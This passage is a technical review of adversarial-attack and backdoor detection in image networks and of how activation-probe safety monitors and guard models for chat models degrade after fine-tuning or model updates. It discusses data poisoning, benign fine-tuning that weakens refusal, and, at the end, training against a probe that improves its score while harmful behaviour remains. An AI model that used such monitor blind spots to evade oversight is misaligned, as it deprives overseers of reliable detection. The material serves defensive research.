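Adversarial fine-tuning minimises the same loss but starts from a pretrained network, which saves time. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, report that it took 1,330 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including the ordinary pretraining, compared with 4,440 seconds for adversarial training from scratch.

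Another method, TRADES, trains on both versions of each image:

L(f(x), y) + β KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̄))

The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image x. The second penalises any difference between the network's predictions for x and for x̄, a perturbed version of x computed with PGD to make that difference large.

### Jumping between clusters

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how attacks change a network's features. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks for 400 epochs, with and without adversarial training, and measured neural collapse on clean and perturbed training images.

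In the ordinary networks, the features of clean images collapsed to a symmetric set of class means. Random noise of the same size as the attack hardly disturbed this pattern, but the attack destroyed it, so images with the same true label no longer formed a cluster. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the wrong labels the network gave them, much of the structure reappeared. The mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of the wrong class. They call this "cluster leaping". This result was not guaranteed, since the attack only pushed features away from the right class without targeting another.

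The attacked features differed from the clean ones in that their group means varied in length and individual features scattered more widely around those means. A detector that uses only direction could easily miss an attacked image in such a network, but one that uses length or distance may still find it.

Adversarial training prevented the leaps on the training data. The networks classified all clean and perturbed training images correctly, and the class means of the two sets pointed in the same directions. The perturbed features were still more spread out around their class means than the clean ones.

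TRADES networks also fitted both clean and perturbed training images, but they did not collapse. Their collapse measures were roughly ten times larger than under adversarial training on both kinds of image, so a network can be robust without collapsing. TRADES aligns only the predictions for clean and perturbed images. As with the noise penalty R3F, the features can still differ in directions that don't affect the outputs, which may give a detector more to use.

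A detector has to work on new images, and Su and colleagues found much less collapse on test images than on training images. This gap was larger with robust training than with ordinary training. It may be related to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Catastrophic overfitting is a more abrupt failure, in which a network trained on single-step attacks loses its resistance to multi-step ones. There is little direct evidence on how either kind of overfitting affects feature-based detectors, and Su and colleagues did not test a detector.

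### A gap that grows during fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between the last-layer features of clean and attacked images over 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. With three existing methods, the distance tended to grow, which looks like the opposite of alignment. It also grew during adversarial training from scratch.

They attribute the growth to "confused features" that the attack can still manipulate, which their method tries to remove. Two linear layers split the features of an attacked image into two vectors. Training pushes the first vector towards the most likely wrong class, and pushes the second away from the first and towards the clean image's features in the pretrained network. The classifier uses only the second vector. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, compared with 45.5% for plain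 adversarial fine-tuning.

However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to robustness. It was 0.236 with plain fine-tuning, 0.453 with ARREST and 0.212 with the new method. ARREST had almost twice the gap of plain fine-tuning, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher, at 46.2%. The distance also depends on the overall scale of the features, but that scale does not affect a refitted Mahalanobis detector.

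These results are compatible with those of Su and colleagues, who found that the angle between clean and perturbed class means first grew and then shrank during adversarial training. They explain that an attack can't move features far from their class until the classes have separated, so the angle grows as the network becomes more accurate and shrinks once it learns to resist the attack. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning may end before the angle shrinks.

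The two papers also measure different things. Suppose the clean images of a class all have features at (1, 0), and the attack moves half of them to (1, 0.3) and half to (1, −0.3). The class mean stays at (1, 0), so Su and colleagues' measure is zero, even though every image's features have moved by 0.3.

### What alignment would mean for a detector

If robust training gave clean and attacked images the same distribution of features, no score computed from those features could separate them, and AUROC would be 0.5. This is an inference from the geometry, since neither paper measured attack detection.

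Matching class means alone are not enough to produce that result. Suppose clean and attacked features follow Gaussian distributions around the same mean, but the attacked features have twice the standard deviation in every direction. Scoring inputs by their distance from the mean then gives an AUROC of about 0.70 with one direction, 0.80 with two and 0.97 with nine, the number of directions that separate ten classes. Su and colleagues found a wider spread for perturbed images, but their results don't establish how much of the extra spread would remain on new images.

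A robust classifier has less need for a detector because it already classifies many attacked images correctly. However, Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-18 classified 84.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 47.4% under AutoAttack, so the attacks succeeded on about 44% of the images it would otherwise have got right. A detector most needs to catch these successful attacks. They must move features across a decision boundary, while failed attacks probably leave features near the correct class. An AUROC over all attacked images could therefore hide how well the detector catches the successful ones, so a useful test would report the two groups separately.

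### Unfamiliar inputs and robust networks

There is more evidence on the related question of whether adversarial training harms the detection of ordinary OOD images. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of robust classifiers, reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were worse than ordinary networks at detecting OOD images. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall length of the perturbation, did about as well as ordinary ones.

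The strength of the training may explain the difference. Su and colleagues describe 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2 as standard perturbation limits for CIFAR images. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit of 0.50.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) varied the strength of adversarial training across eight pretrained ResNet-50 networks. Weak ℓ2 training had little effect on OOD detection, but strong training made it much worse. At ε = 1, the error of a detector based on softmax confidence was 15.32% higher than on an ordinary network, averaged over eight OOD sets. Softmax confidence was nearly the best of the detectors tested on the robust networks, so switching to one of the others would not have recovered the lost performance.

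Even this does not show that the robust features had lost the information. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and concluded that a detector's success depends mainly on how well its scoring rule suits the features that a training method produces. Some detectors, such as ReAct and SCALE, rely on particular properties of ordinarily trained networks. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large activations, which helps only if unfamiliar inputs tend to cause them. A detector designed for robust features might therefore do better than those tested so far.

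Adversarial training also gives little protection when an attacker perturbs an OOD image so that the network treats it as familiar. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks reached their target class up to four times as often when they started from OOD images as from CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training constrains a network only around its training images, so the network's behaviour elsewhere can stay largely unchanged.

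*HALO* (2025) illustrates this with points in the plane. Two squares in the centre contain the familiar classes, and two squares in opposite corners contain OOD points. A network could correctly classify the familiar points and detect the OOD points even under attack, but adversarial training for classification alone, including TRADES, does not produce one. The paper argues that training must include attacks on both familiar and OOD examples.

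*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reached a similar conclusion after finding that almost all the OOD defences it tested did worse than chance under attack. Its method extracts features with a pretrained robust network, then adversarially trains a separate network on them to tell familiar from OOD inputs. Robust features evidently still carry some information about whether an input is unfamiliar, but a network has to be trained specifically to extract it reliably.

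### Detecting attacks on ordinary networks

Most tests of attack detection use ordinary networks, where cluster leaping can already cause problems. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) plotted features of clean and attacked handwritten digits. The attacked digits formed their own clusters, which overlapped the clean clusters of the wrong classes. If this overlap also exists in the full feature space, it is close to feature collapse in the strict sense, with attacked images in place of OOD ones.

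This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the attack minimised the distance to the centre of the wrong class. But Joe and colleagues also found overlap in an ordinary classifier and in networks with existing detectors. To address this, they train the network to place attacked images in a separate cluster, so that distance can again help detect them.

The overlap fits a broader finding in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter et al., 2026) that attacked inputs often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. A detector that looks for low confidence or sensitivity to small further changes would miss attacks in such a region.

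However, overlap does not always occur. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, compared three representations for detecting 16 kinds of attack on AlexNet, an older image network, trained on CIFAR-10. One of these, the knowledge matrix, records how much each input value contributes to each class output, given the network's local behaviour around the image. Armenta fitted six detectors to clean images only. The table gives their AUROC averaged over the attacks.

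| Detector | Penultimate layer | Knowledge matrix | All layers joined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 0.917 | 0.638 | 0.208 |
| Kernel density | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.289 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.904 | 0.798 | 0.165 |
| Isolation forest | 0.853 | 0.518 | 0.175 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.847 | 0.374 | 0.176 |
| One-class SVM | 0.512 | 0.550 | 0.356 |

The penultimate layer gave the best results with five of the six detectors, and the sixth worked poorly on every representation. An attacked image may therefore move towards another class and still be unusual enough for a distance detector to find it. The results of Su and colleagues suggest that its feature may have an unusual length or lie at the edge of the cluster.

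Joining the layers' features into one long vector gave AUROCs far below chance, so attacked images consistently looked more typical than clean ones. The joined features did carry a signal, since reversing the Mahalanobis ranking would give 0.792. Extra layers can help if the detector doesn't treat them as one long vector. The multi-layer detector by Lee and colleagues computes a separate score for each layer and learns from labelled attacks how to weight the scores. It reached 0.937, although the other detectors did not have labelled attacks to learn from.

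The comparison covers one small network that was not adversarially trained. Armenta took the figures from surviving tables because the underlying detector scores no longer exist, so others would have to repeat the experiment to check the figures.

Comparing layers can also reveal an attack that no single layer shows clearly. Su and colleagues found that attacked images clustered by true class as much as clean ones did at the early layers of ordinary networks. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class mean at these layers was correct about 40% of the time, even though the attack had reduced the full network's accuracy to zero. An attacked image of a cat may therefore be near other cats at an early layer but among dogs at the final layer.

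Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, build a detector on this kind of disagreement. They assume that an attack causes large shifts at only a few layers. Using clean images alone, they train small networks to reconstruct each earlier layer's features from those of the last hidden layer. If e_k is the squared reconstruction error for layer k, H is entropy and L is the number of hidden layers, the score is

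(log(L − 1) − H(softmax(e))) × log(mean of e)

The first factor is large when the error is concentrated in a few layers, and the second is large when the average error is high. The score is their product, so when the average error is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, concentrating the error lowers the score instead of raising it as intended. The final detector avoids this problem by converting the score to a standard normal scale and squaring it, so it flags unusually low values as well as high ones. It also adds a second score, based on how much the network's output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

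Robust training should weaken this signal for attacks that fail, because the early and late layers would then agree on the correct class, though this is also an inference. The signal might survive for attacks that succeed.

### A signal that appears after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also create a signal that the original network lacks. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, studied attacks on a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise sentiment in film reviews. They measured how unevenly a layer responds to small changes, rather than where a text's features lie. If a layer scales changes by a factor of 4 in one direction and 0.1 in another, its condition number is the ratio of the two, 40.

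In the presentation slides, texts attacked with TextFooler had an average condition number of 38.5 at layer 12, the last layer, compared with 20.2 for clean texts. TextFooler and PWWS replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. The table gives the AUROC for each attack.

| Attack | Fine-tuned, layer 9 | Fine-tuned, layer 12 | Original, layer 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TextFooler | 0.544 | 0.907 | 0.517 |
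| PWWS | 0.575 | 0.859 | 0.502 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.522 | 0.847 | 0.545 |

The cosine distance between representations was close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.58, so changes in direction gave little sign of an attack.

Sapenov and Sapenov conclude that fine-tuning creates the signal, which fits the table. But attacks on a sentiment classifier target the boundary that fine-tuning creates, which the original BERT lacks. The condition number may simply be high near the boundary, where many attacks stop because the label has just changed. In that case, clean texts with mixed sentiment would raise false alarms. The slides describe the signal as independent of softmax confidence but give no measurement to support this.

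The abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* reports instead that attacked texts had lower condition numbers and that the difference appeared at early layers, with AUROCs of 0.72 for TextFooler, 0.75 for DeepWordBug and 0.59 for PWWS. The slides show almost no signal at early layers and higher condition numbers for attacked texts at layer 12. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.29 for the AUROC of 0.59, which suggests a sample of a few dozen texts at most, while the slides use 1,000 texts per attack. The larger sample makes the slides more credible, but the reversal still needs an explanation before anyone relies on this signal.

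### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training images and changes their labels. The trained network behaves normally except on images that contain the trigger. A developer can look for the altered training images by checking for images whose features differ from those of clean ones.

Many methods check only the last hidden layer, where poisoned images may form a separate cluster within the class the attacker chose. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that this is not always the best layer to check. The study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images poisoned, and plotted the features at several depths. The BadNets attack uses a fixed, visible trigger, while the WaNet attack uses a subtle one that varies with the image.

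| Attack | Labels of poisoned images | Separation from clean images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Shifted to the next class | Visible at layers 6 and 10, weaker in deeper layers |
| BadNets | Random | Visible at layers 6 and 10 |
| WaNet | Shifted to the next class | Not evident at most layers |

Neural collapse could plausibly explain the first row. Poisoned images are part of the training set, so training pulls them, like clean images, towards the mean of their labelled class. Under full collapse, poisoned and clean images with the same label would lie at the same point in the last layer, and a detector could separate them only by reading an earlier layer. The plots are two-dimensional projections, so the two groups could still be separated in the WaNet network's full feature space even though the plots don't show it.

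Attackers who know how a detector works can also deliberately suppress the separation it relies on, both for attacked inputs and for poisoned data. Tests against attackers who lack this knowledge therefore tend to overestimate how well the detector works.

FLARE, Hou and colleagues' method, reads all the hidden layers. It takes the least typical value from each feature map and joins these values into one vector per image. It then groups the images by density, leaving out the last few layers if they split the clean images into separate classes. It flags whichever of the two main groups holds together over the wider range of densities, because images with the same trigger should form a compact cluster.

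Density here is the inverse of the distance between neighbouring images. A group that forms when this distance is 2 and splits at 0.2 lasts from density 0.5 to 5, a range of 4.5. One that forms at 2 and splits at 1 has a range of 0.5. FLARE would flag the first group because its range is larger. Hou and colleagues report that FLARE works against 22 attacks. But the detection step always labels one of the two groups as poisoned, even if the dataset is clean, so a developer needs some other reason to suspect the data before removing anything.

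## Safety probes and guard models after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The model may have stopped representing harmful requests differently from harmless ones, or it may still represent the difference but refuse less often. A developer who uses a probe to catch harmful requests needs to know which happened, because the probe can work only if the model still represents the difference.

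### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

Suppose a probe's scores follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2 catches 97.7% of harmful requests and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. The table shows three ways fine-tuning might change the scores. The last column uses a new threshold that again flags 2.3% of harmless requests.

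| Change | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | Caught, old threshold | Caught, new threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Both means fall by 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| Only the harmful mean falls | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The means coincide | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

If both means fall by 2, the probe still ranks requests as well as before, and moving the threshold to 0 restores its original performance. If only the harmful mean falls by 2, no threshold does so, and catching 97.7% of harmful requests again would mean flagging half of the harmless ones. If the means coincide, the score no longer carries information about harm.

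The catch rate at the old threshold is 50% whether both means fall or only the harmful one does. The share of harmless requests flagged distinguishes the two cases, since it drops from 2.3% to 0.003% if both means fall but stays at 2.3% if only the harmful mean falls.

After fine-tuning, a frozen probe's catch rate at its original threshold shows how well the deployed detector still works, and its AUROC shows whether the old direction still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Recalibrating the probe keeps its weights but sets a new threshold. If that restores its performance, the scores had only shifted. Setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate requires only harmless prompts, but measuring the catch rate at that threshold requires labelled harmful ones.

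A refitted probe learns new weights from the fine-tuned model's activations on labelled harmful and harmless examples. It can therefore detect a difference between the two classes that has moved to another direction. Suppose harmless features have mean (0, 0), fine-tuning moves the harmful mean from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. A frozen probe that reads only the first axis falls to an AUROC of 0.5, while a refitted probe reaches 0.998.

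A refitted linear probe can fail even when the information survives in a nonlinear form, or at another layer or token. It can also succeed by detecting only a difference in writing style between the two sets of requests.

### A study of 138 fine-tuned models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen, refitted and nonlinear probes on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a mixture of experts. The researchers fine-tuned every model with LoRA on five harmless datasets, with three seeds each, and fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets. Of the five datasets, three contained general instructions or coding tasks, one contained mathematics problems and one contained medical exam questions.

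Another language model judged whether each answer complied with the harmful request. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. Instruction data caused nearly all of these cases. In the most extreme case, a version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning.

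A chat model receives each request inside a template that ends with tokens marking the start of the model's turn. The researchers probed each layer at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. For each layer and position, they fitted a linear probe to the original model on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and tested it on 288 others of each kind.

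Separation here is the difference between the mean harmful and harmless scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The table gives the fine-tuned model's separation as a share of the original model's, so 1 means no change. Each figure is a median over models.

| Probe | Refusal | Separation kept, request's last token | Separation kept, template's last token |
|---|---|---:|---:|
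| Frozen linear | Weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Frozen linear | Preserved | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear | Weakened | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Refitted linear | Preserved | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear | Weakened | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Frozen nonlinear | Preserved | 1.01 | 0.90 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, and with its original threshold it classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly. This includes the Ministral model that complied with nearly everything, so its loss of refusal can't come from losing the distinction between the two classes at this token. Where refusal weakened, the features at this token moved by a median of 0.54 times the original distance between the class means, but the separation along the probe's direction remained intact.

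### The token before the answer

At the template's last token, the representations of harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were. Where refusal weakened, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. It never flagged a harmless request. This resembles the worked case in which only the harmful mean falls.

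Yet AUROC at this token was still at least 0.981, because the two groups had started far apart. If the original separation were 8 standard deviations, keeping 38% of it would leave about 3. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, AUROC would fall only from almost exactly 1 to 0.984. A new threshold could still separate the groups well, although the frozen probe had lost most of its margin.

The refitted probe kept 0.67 of the separation, so part of the frozen probe's loss came from a change in direction. The rest came from harmful and harmless requests becoming harder for a linear probe to separate at this token. This is still far from feature collapse in the strict sense, because the two kinds of request keep clearly different features.

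Some of the change is unrelated to harm. Cao and colleagues also froze a probe that detected whether a request was long. At the template's last token, this probe kept 58% of its separation in models whose refusal weakened and 72% in the others. Fine-tuning trains the model to write answers, and the first token of every answer depends on this position, so a general change here is unsurprising. But the harmfulness probe's separation tracked refusal much more closely. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the harmfulness probe's remaining separation was −0.87 at the template's last token and 0.16 at the request's last token.

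The same pattern appeared within individual models. On a scale where the original harmless requests average 0 and the harmful ones average 1, harmful requests that a model went on to answer had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the answered ones still scored 0.95. There were exceptions, such as one version of Llama-3.1-8B that declined a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria even though the request's score had fallen from 0.97 to 0.30. The correlation does not show that the change at the template's last token causes the loss of refusal, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that it does.

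The near-perfect AUROCs are a poor guide to how the probes would perform in deployment, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. The result held for pairs of requests with equal word counts, so length does not explain it, but other differences between the sources might. The original models' probes reached AUROCs of only 0.83 to 0.96 when separating harmful requests in new benchmarks from ordinary requests, and 0.67 to 0.93 when separating them from harmless requests written to look harmful.

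The threshold transferred even worse. Before any fine-tuning, it caught only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests at the request's last token. At the template's last token, it caught 97% to 99%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless requests written to look harmful. A probe that reads the request's last token is stable under fine-tuning, but a change in the requests may harm it more than fine-tuning would have. It was also less stable on the new sources. Where refusal weakened, the probes kept a median of 0.84 of their separation at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's.

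Harmful fine-tuning has similar effects on frozen probes. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the probes still largely ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but their fixed thresholds often failed.

### Thresholds after ordinary updates

A fixed threshold can also fail when the model is replaced by another public release. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on 16 updates, such as from a base model to its chat version or from one release to the next. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

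AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 tests, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of them and fell by more than half in one. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The share of harmful prompts flagged also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, as expected if both groups' scores had moved up. After a later update to the chat model, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. That update also changed how the model encodes word positions and how far back it attends, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop.

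Most of the change in false alarms comes from changes in the mean and spread of the scores for harmless inputs. Suppose these scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.8)/1.2 ≈ 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and it flags about 10% of them.

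Shire and Kim turned this calculation into a check that uses only stored harmless prompts. Across the layers of their first set of updates, the check flagged 91.8% of cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A check for large drops in AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases where the rate had changed that much. Setting a new threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

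However, harmless prompts can't reveal every failure. Cao and colleagues found that, at the template's last token, scores for harmless prompts barely changed while scores for many harmful prompts fell below the threshold. Checking only the harmless prompts would have revealed almost nothing wrong, and resetting the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate might hardly have moved it. Developers also need a stored set of labelled harmful prompts to catch this kind of failure.

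### When the ranking changes too

Updates sometimes damage the ranking as well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that call for refusal. After two chat models were fine-tuned, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, depending on the training method. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused such a drop in only 1% to 3% of cases.

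The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, including quantisation, 57% of the personal-information probes, 36% of the harmfulness probes and 8% of the refusal probes had a drop of this size. Some of the fine-tuning data taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

In 42 tests, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that most of the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It passes the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns a linear map A from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to A·h_new(x), where h_new(x) is the updated model's representation. This restored the harmfulness probes to an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

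Restoring a probe's ranking of inputs doesn't necessarily restore its false-alarm rate at the old threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted similar maps by ridge regression, the frozen probes kept their AUROC, but the false-alarm rate still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. A developer who realigns the activations should therefore also reset the threshold.

None of Shire and Kim's 18 tests would count as damaged under Duan's criteria, so the two studies found very different effects on ranking. The choice of token may explain part of the difference. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at or near the position where Cao and colleagues found the largest changes, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. Shire and Kim also chose the layer with the best AUROC, while Duan tested six fixed layers. No study has varied these choices together on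 the same updates.

A change in direction alone need not reduce a probe's performance much. Tsatsos found that when developers trained models on the outputs of stronger ones, the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts turned by 30° to 35°, but the AUROC of transferred probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. The geometry makes this less surprising, because in the worked case a 30° turn leaves cos 30° ≈ 87% of the gap between the means along the old direction. If the spread stays the same, the gap falls from 4 to 3.46 and AUROC from 0.998 to 0.993.

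### The claim that guard models collapse

A guard model is a language model trained to recognise unsafe requests or answers, often to protect another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) claim in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that fine-tuning on harmless data can erase the difference between how guard models represent harmful and harmless inputs. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that Cao and colleagues also used.

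The table compares each model before and after fine-tuning. The geometric measures come from the final layer. The Fisher score is the distance between the harmful and harmless means divided by the sum of the average distances within each group. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another, and equals 1 when the arrangements match.

| Measure | Granite Guardian, 2B | LlamaGuard 3, 8B | WildGuard, 7B |
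|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Distance between class means | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

Only Granite Guardian collapsed. In LlamaGuard, class separation weakened but refusal rose, while WildGuard refused less often despite a slightly higher Fisher score. The distance between WildGuard's class means shrank, which Hossain and colleagues cite as a sign that its geometry eroded. But the distances within the classes shrank by about the same proportion, and uniform shrinkage does not affect a refitted detector.

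The refusal figures are weak evidence because they come from searching for keywords in answers to only 20 harmful prompts. WildGuard's drop from 35% to 5% means it refused one prompt instead of seven. Keyword search also suits guard models poorly because they normally output a verdict such as "unsafe", which may not match any refusal phrase. Before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. A separate test with a language model as judge gives better evidence that WildGuard got worse, with successful attacks rising from 9.2% to 17.1%.

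A probe can also work well when the Fisher score is low. Suppose two classes have means 4 apart along one axis and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The average distance from a point to its class mean is about 10, so the Fisher score is about 4/(10 + 10) = 0.2. A probe that uses only that axis has an AUROC of 0.998, because the other 99 dimensions increase the distances but don't affect the probe's output.

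Granite's result would be a real loss of information at that layer, because every prompt would receive the same features. But the exact zeros suggest that the final layer may have output only zeros, which would also explain the cosine similarity of 0.00 between the new and original features. A numerical failure during training could cause both that output and the model's incoherent text.

Hossain and colleagues instead argue that guard models concentrate safety information in a few directions, which fine-tuning then overwrites. As evidence, they report that 77% of the change in Granite's features lay along the directions they had chosen to represent safety. If the new features were all zero, that figure would describe only the original features. Checking the activations on harmless text and repeating the run with different seeds would help decide between the explanations.

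Their repair penalises changes along these directions during fine-tuning. With it, Granite refused 75% of the harmful prompts and had a Fisher score of 0.55. The repair avoids the collapse, but its success doesn't establish the cause, because the penalty may also have kept training numerically stable.

These results don't contradict those of Cao and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of model and measured different things. Cao and colleagues tested no guard models, and Hossain and colleagues fitted no probe and reported no AUROC. Hossain and colleagues read only the last token of the input. If that input included a chat template, Cao and colleagues also found weaker separation at this position. LlamaGuard and WildGuard fit that finding reasonably well. Granite would be an exception, unless its result is an artefact. Frozen and refitted probes at both token positions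 would show whether the difference is still present earlier in that model.

### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a language model's embeddings of online comments and froze it. They then perturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update, without actually updating the model. A perturbation of 0.02, which they describe as a rotation of about 1°, reduced the classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50.

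The turn was in fact much larger than 1°. Each embedding has length 1, so noise with a total length of 0.02 would indeed turn it by about 1°. But the formula for the Gaussian test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. In d dimensions, this noise has a length of about

0.02 √d

and is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. The paper lists embeddings with 896 and 1,024 dimensions, which gives noise lengths of 0.60 and 0.64 and turns of about 31° and 33°. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the turn would be about 52°.

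Tsatsos found rotations of a similar size in real models, but the probes kept working. The results differ because Gaussian noise moves each input's features in a different random direction, which hides information. Fine-tuning changes the function that produces the features, and similar inputs tend to move in similar ways. A refitted probe can adjust to a shared rotation, but it can't remove noise that differs for every input. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations may not reflect real updates.

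Their explanation for the sharp drop is also incomplete. They estimate that the classifier's score has a size of about 1 and that the noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.6. Noise of that size would flip the score's sign only about 5% of the time, far too rarely to reduce the classifier to chance. They do not account for the classifier dividing each coordinate by its spread, which can greatly magnify noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

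Sahoo and colleagues also report near-chance AUROC after adding the same vector to every embedding, which is harder to explain. This shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, so it can't change their order. The method then rescales the embeddings to length 1, but for a small vector in a random direction, this should barely affect the order. The code may therefore not match the formula.

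The paper also claims that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. But it compares a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference in size could be the cause.

The classifier's confidence gave little warning of the failure. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, while accuracy fell to about 52%. Developers who monitor only confidence could miss a similar failure after a real update, whatever its cause.

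### Distance moved and safety lost

How far a model's features move is a poor guide to how much safety the model has lost. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that the average distance from the original features stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Training on harmless tasks moved the features further. Similarly, among the guard models, LlamaGuard's features moved almost as far as Granite's along the directions chosen to represent safety (46.0 compared with 48.6), but LlamaGuard kept most of its class separation.

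In the worked case, moving every feature by 10 at right angles to the probe's weight vector would leave the scores unchanged, but moving every feature down by 2 along that vector would make the old threshold miss half of the harmful requests. Average distance doesn't depend on the direction of movement, so it also can't show whether harmful and harmless requests moved in the same direction or towards each other.

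Developers who train a model to improve a probe's score cannot safely rely on that score instead of testing the model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against a fixed probe improved the probe's score while the harmful behaviour largely remained.
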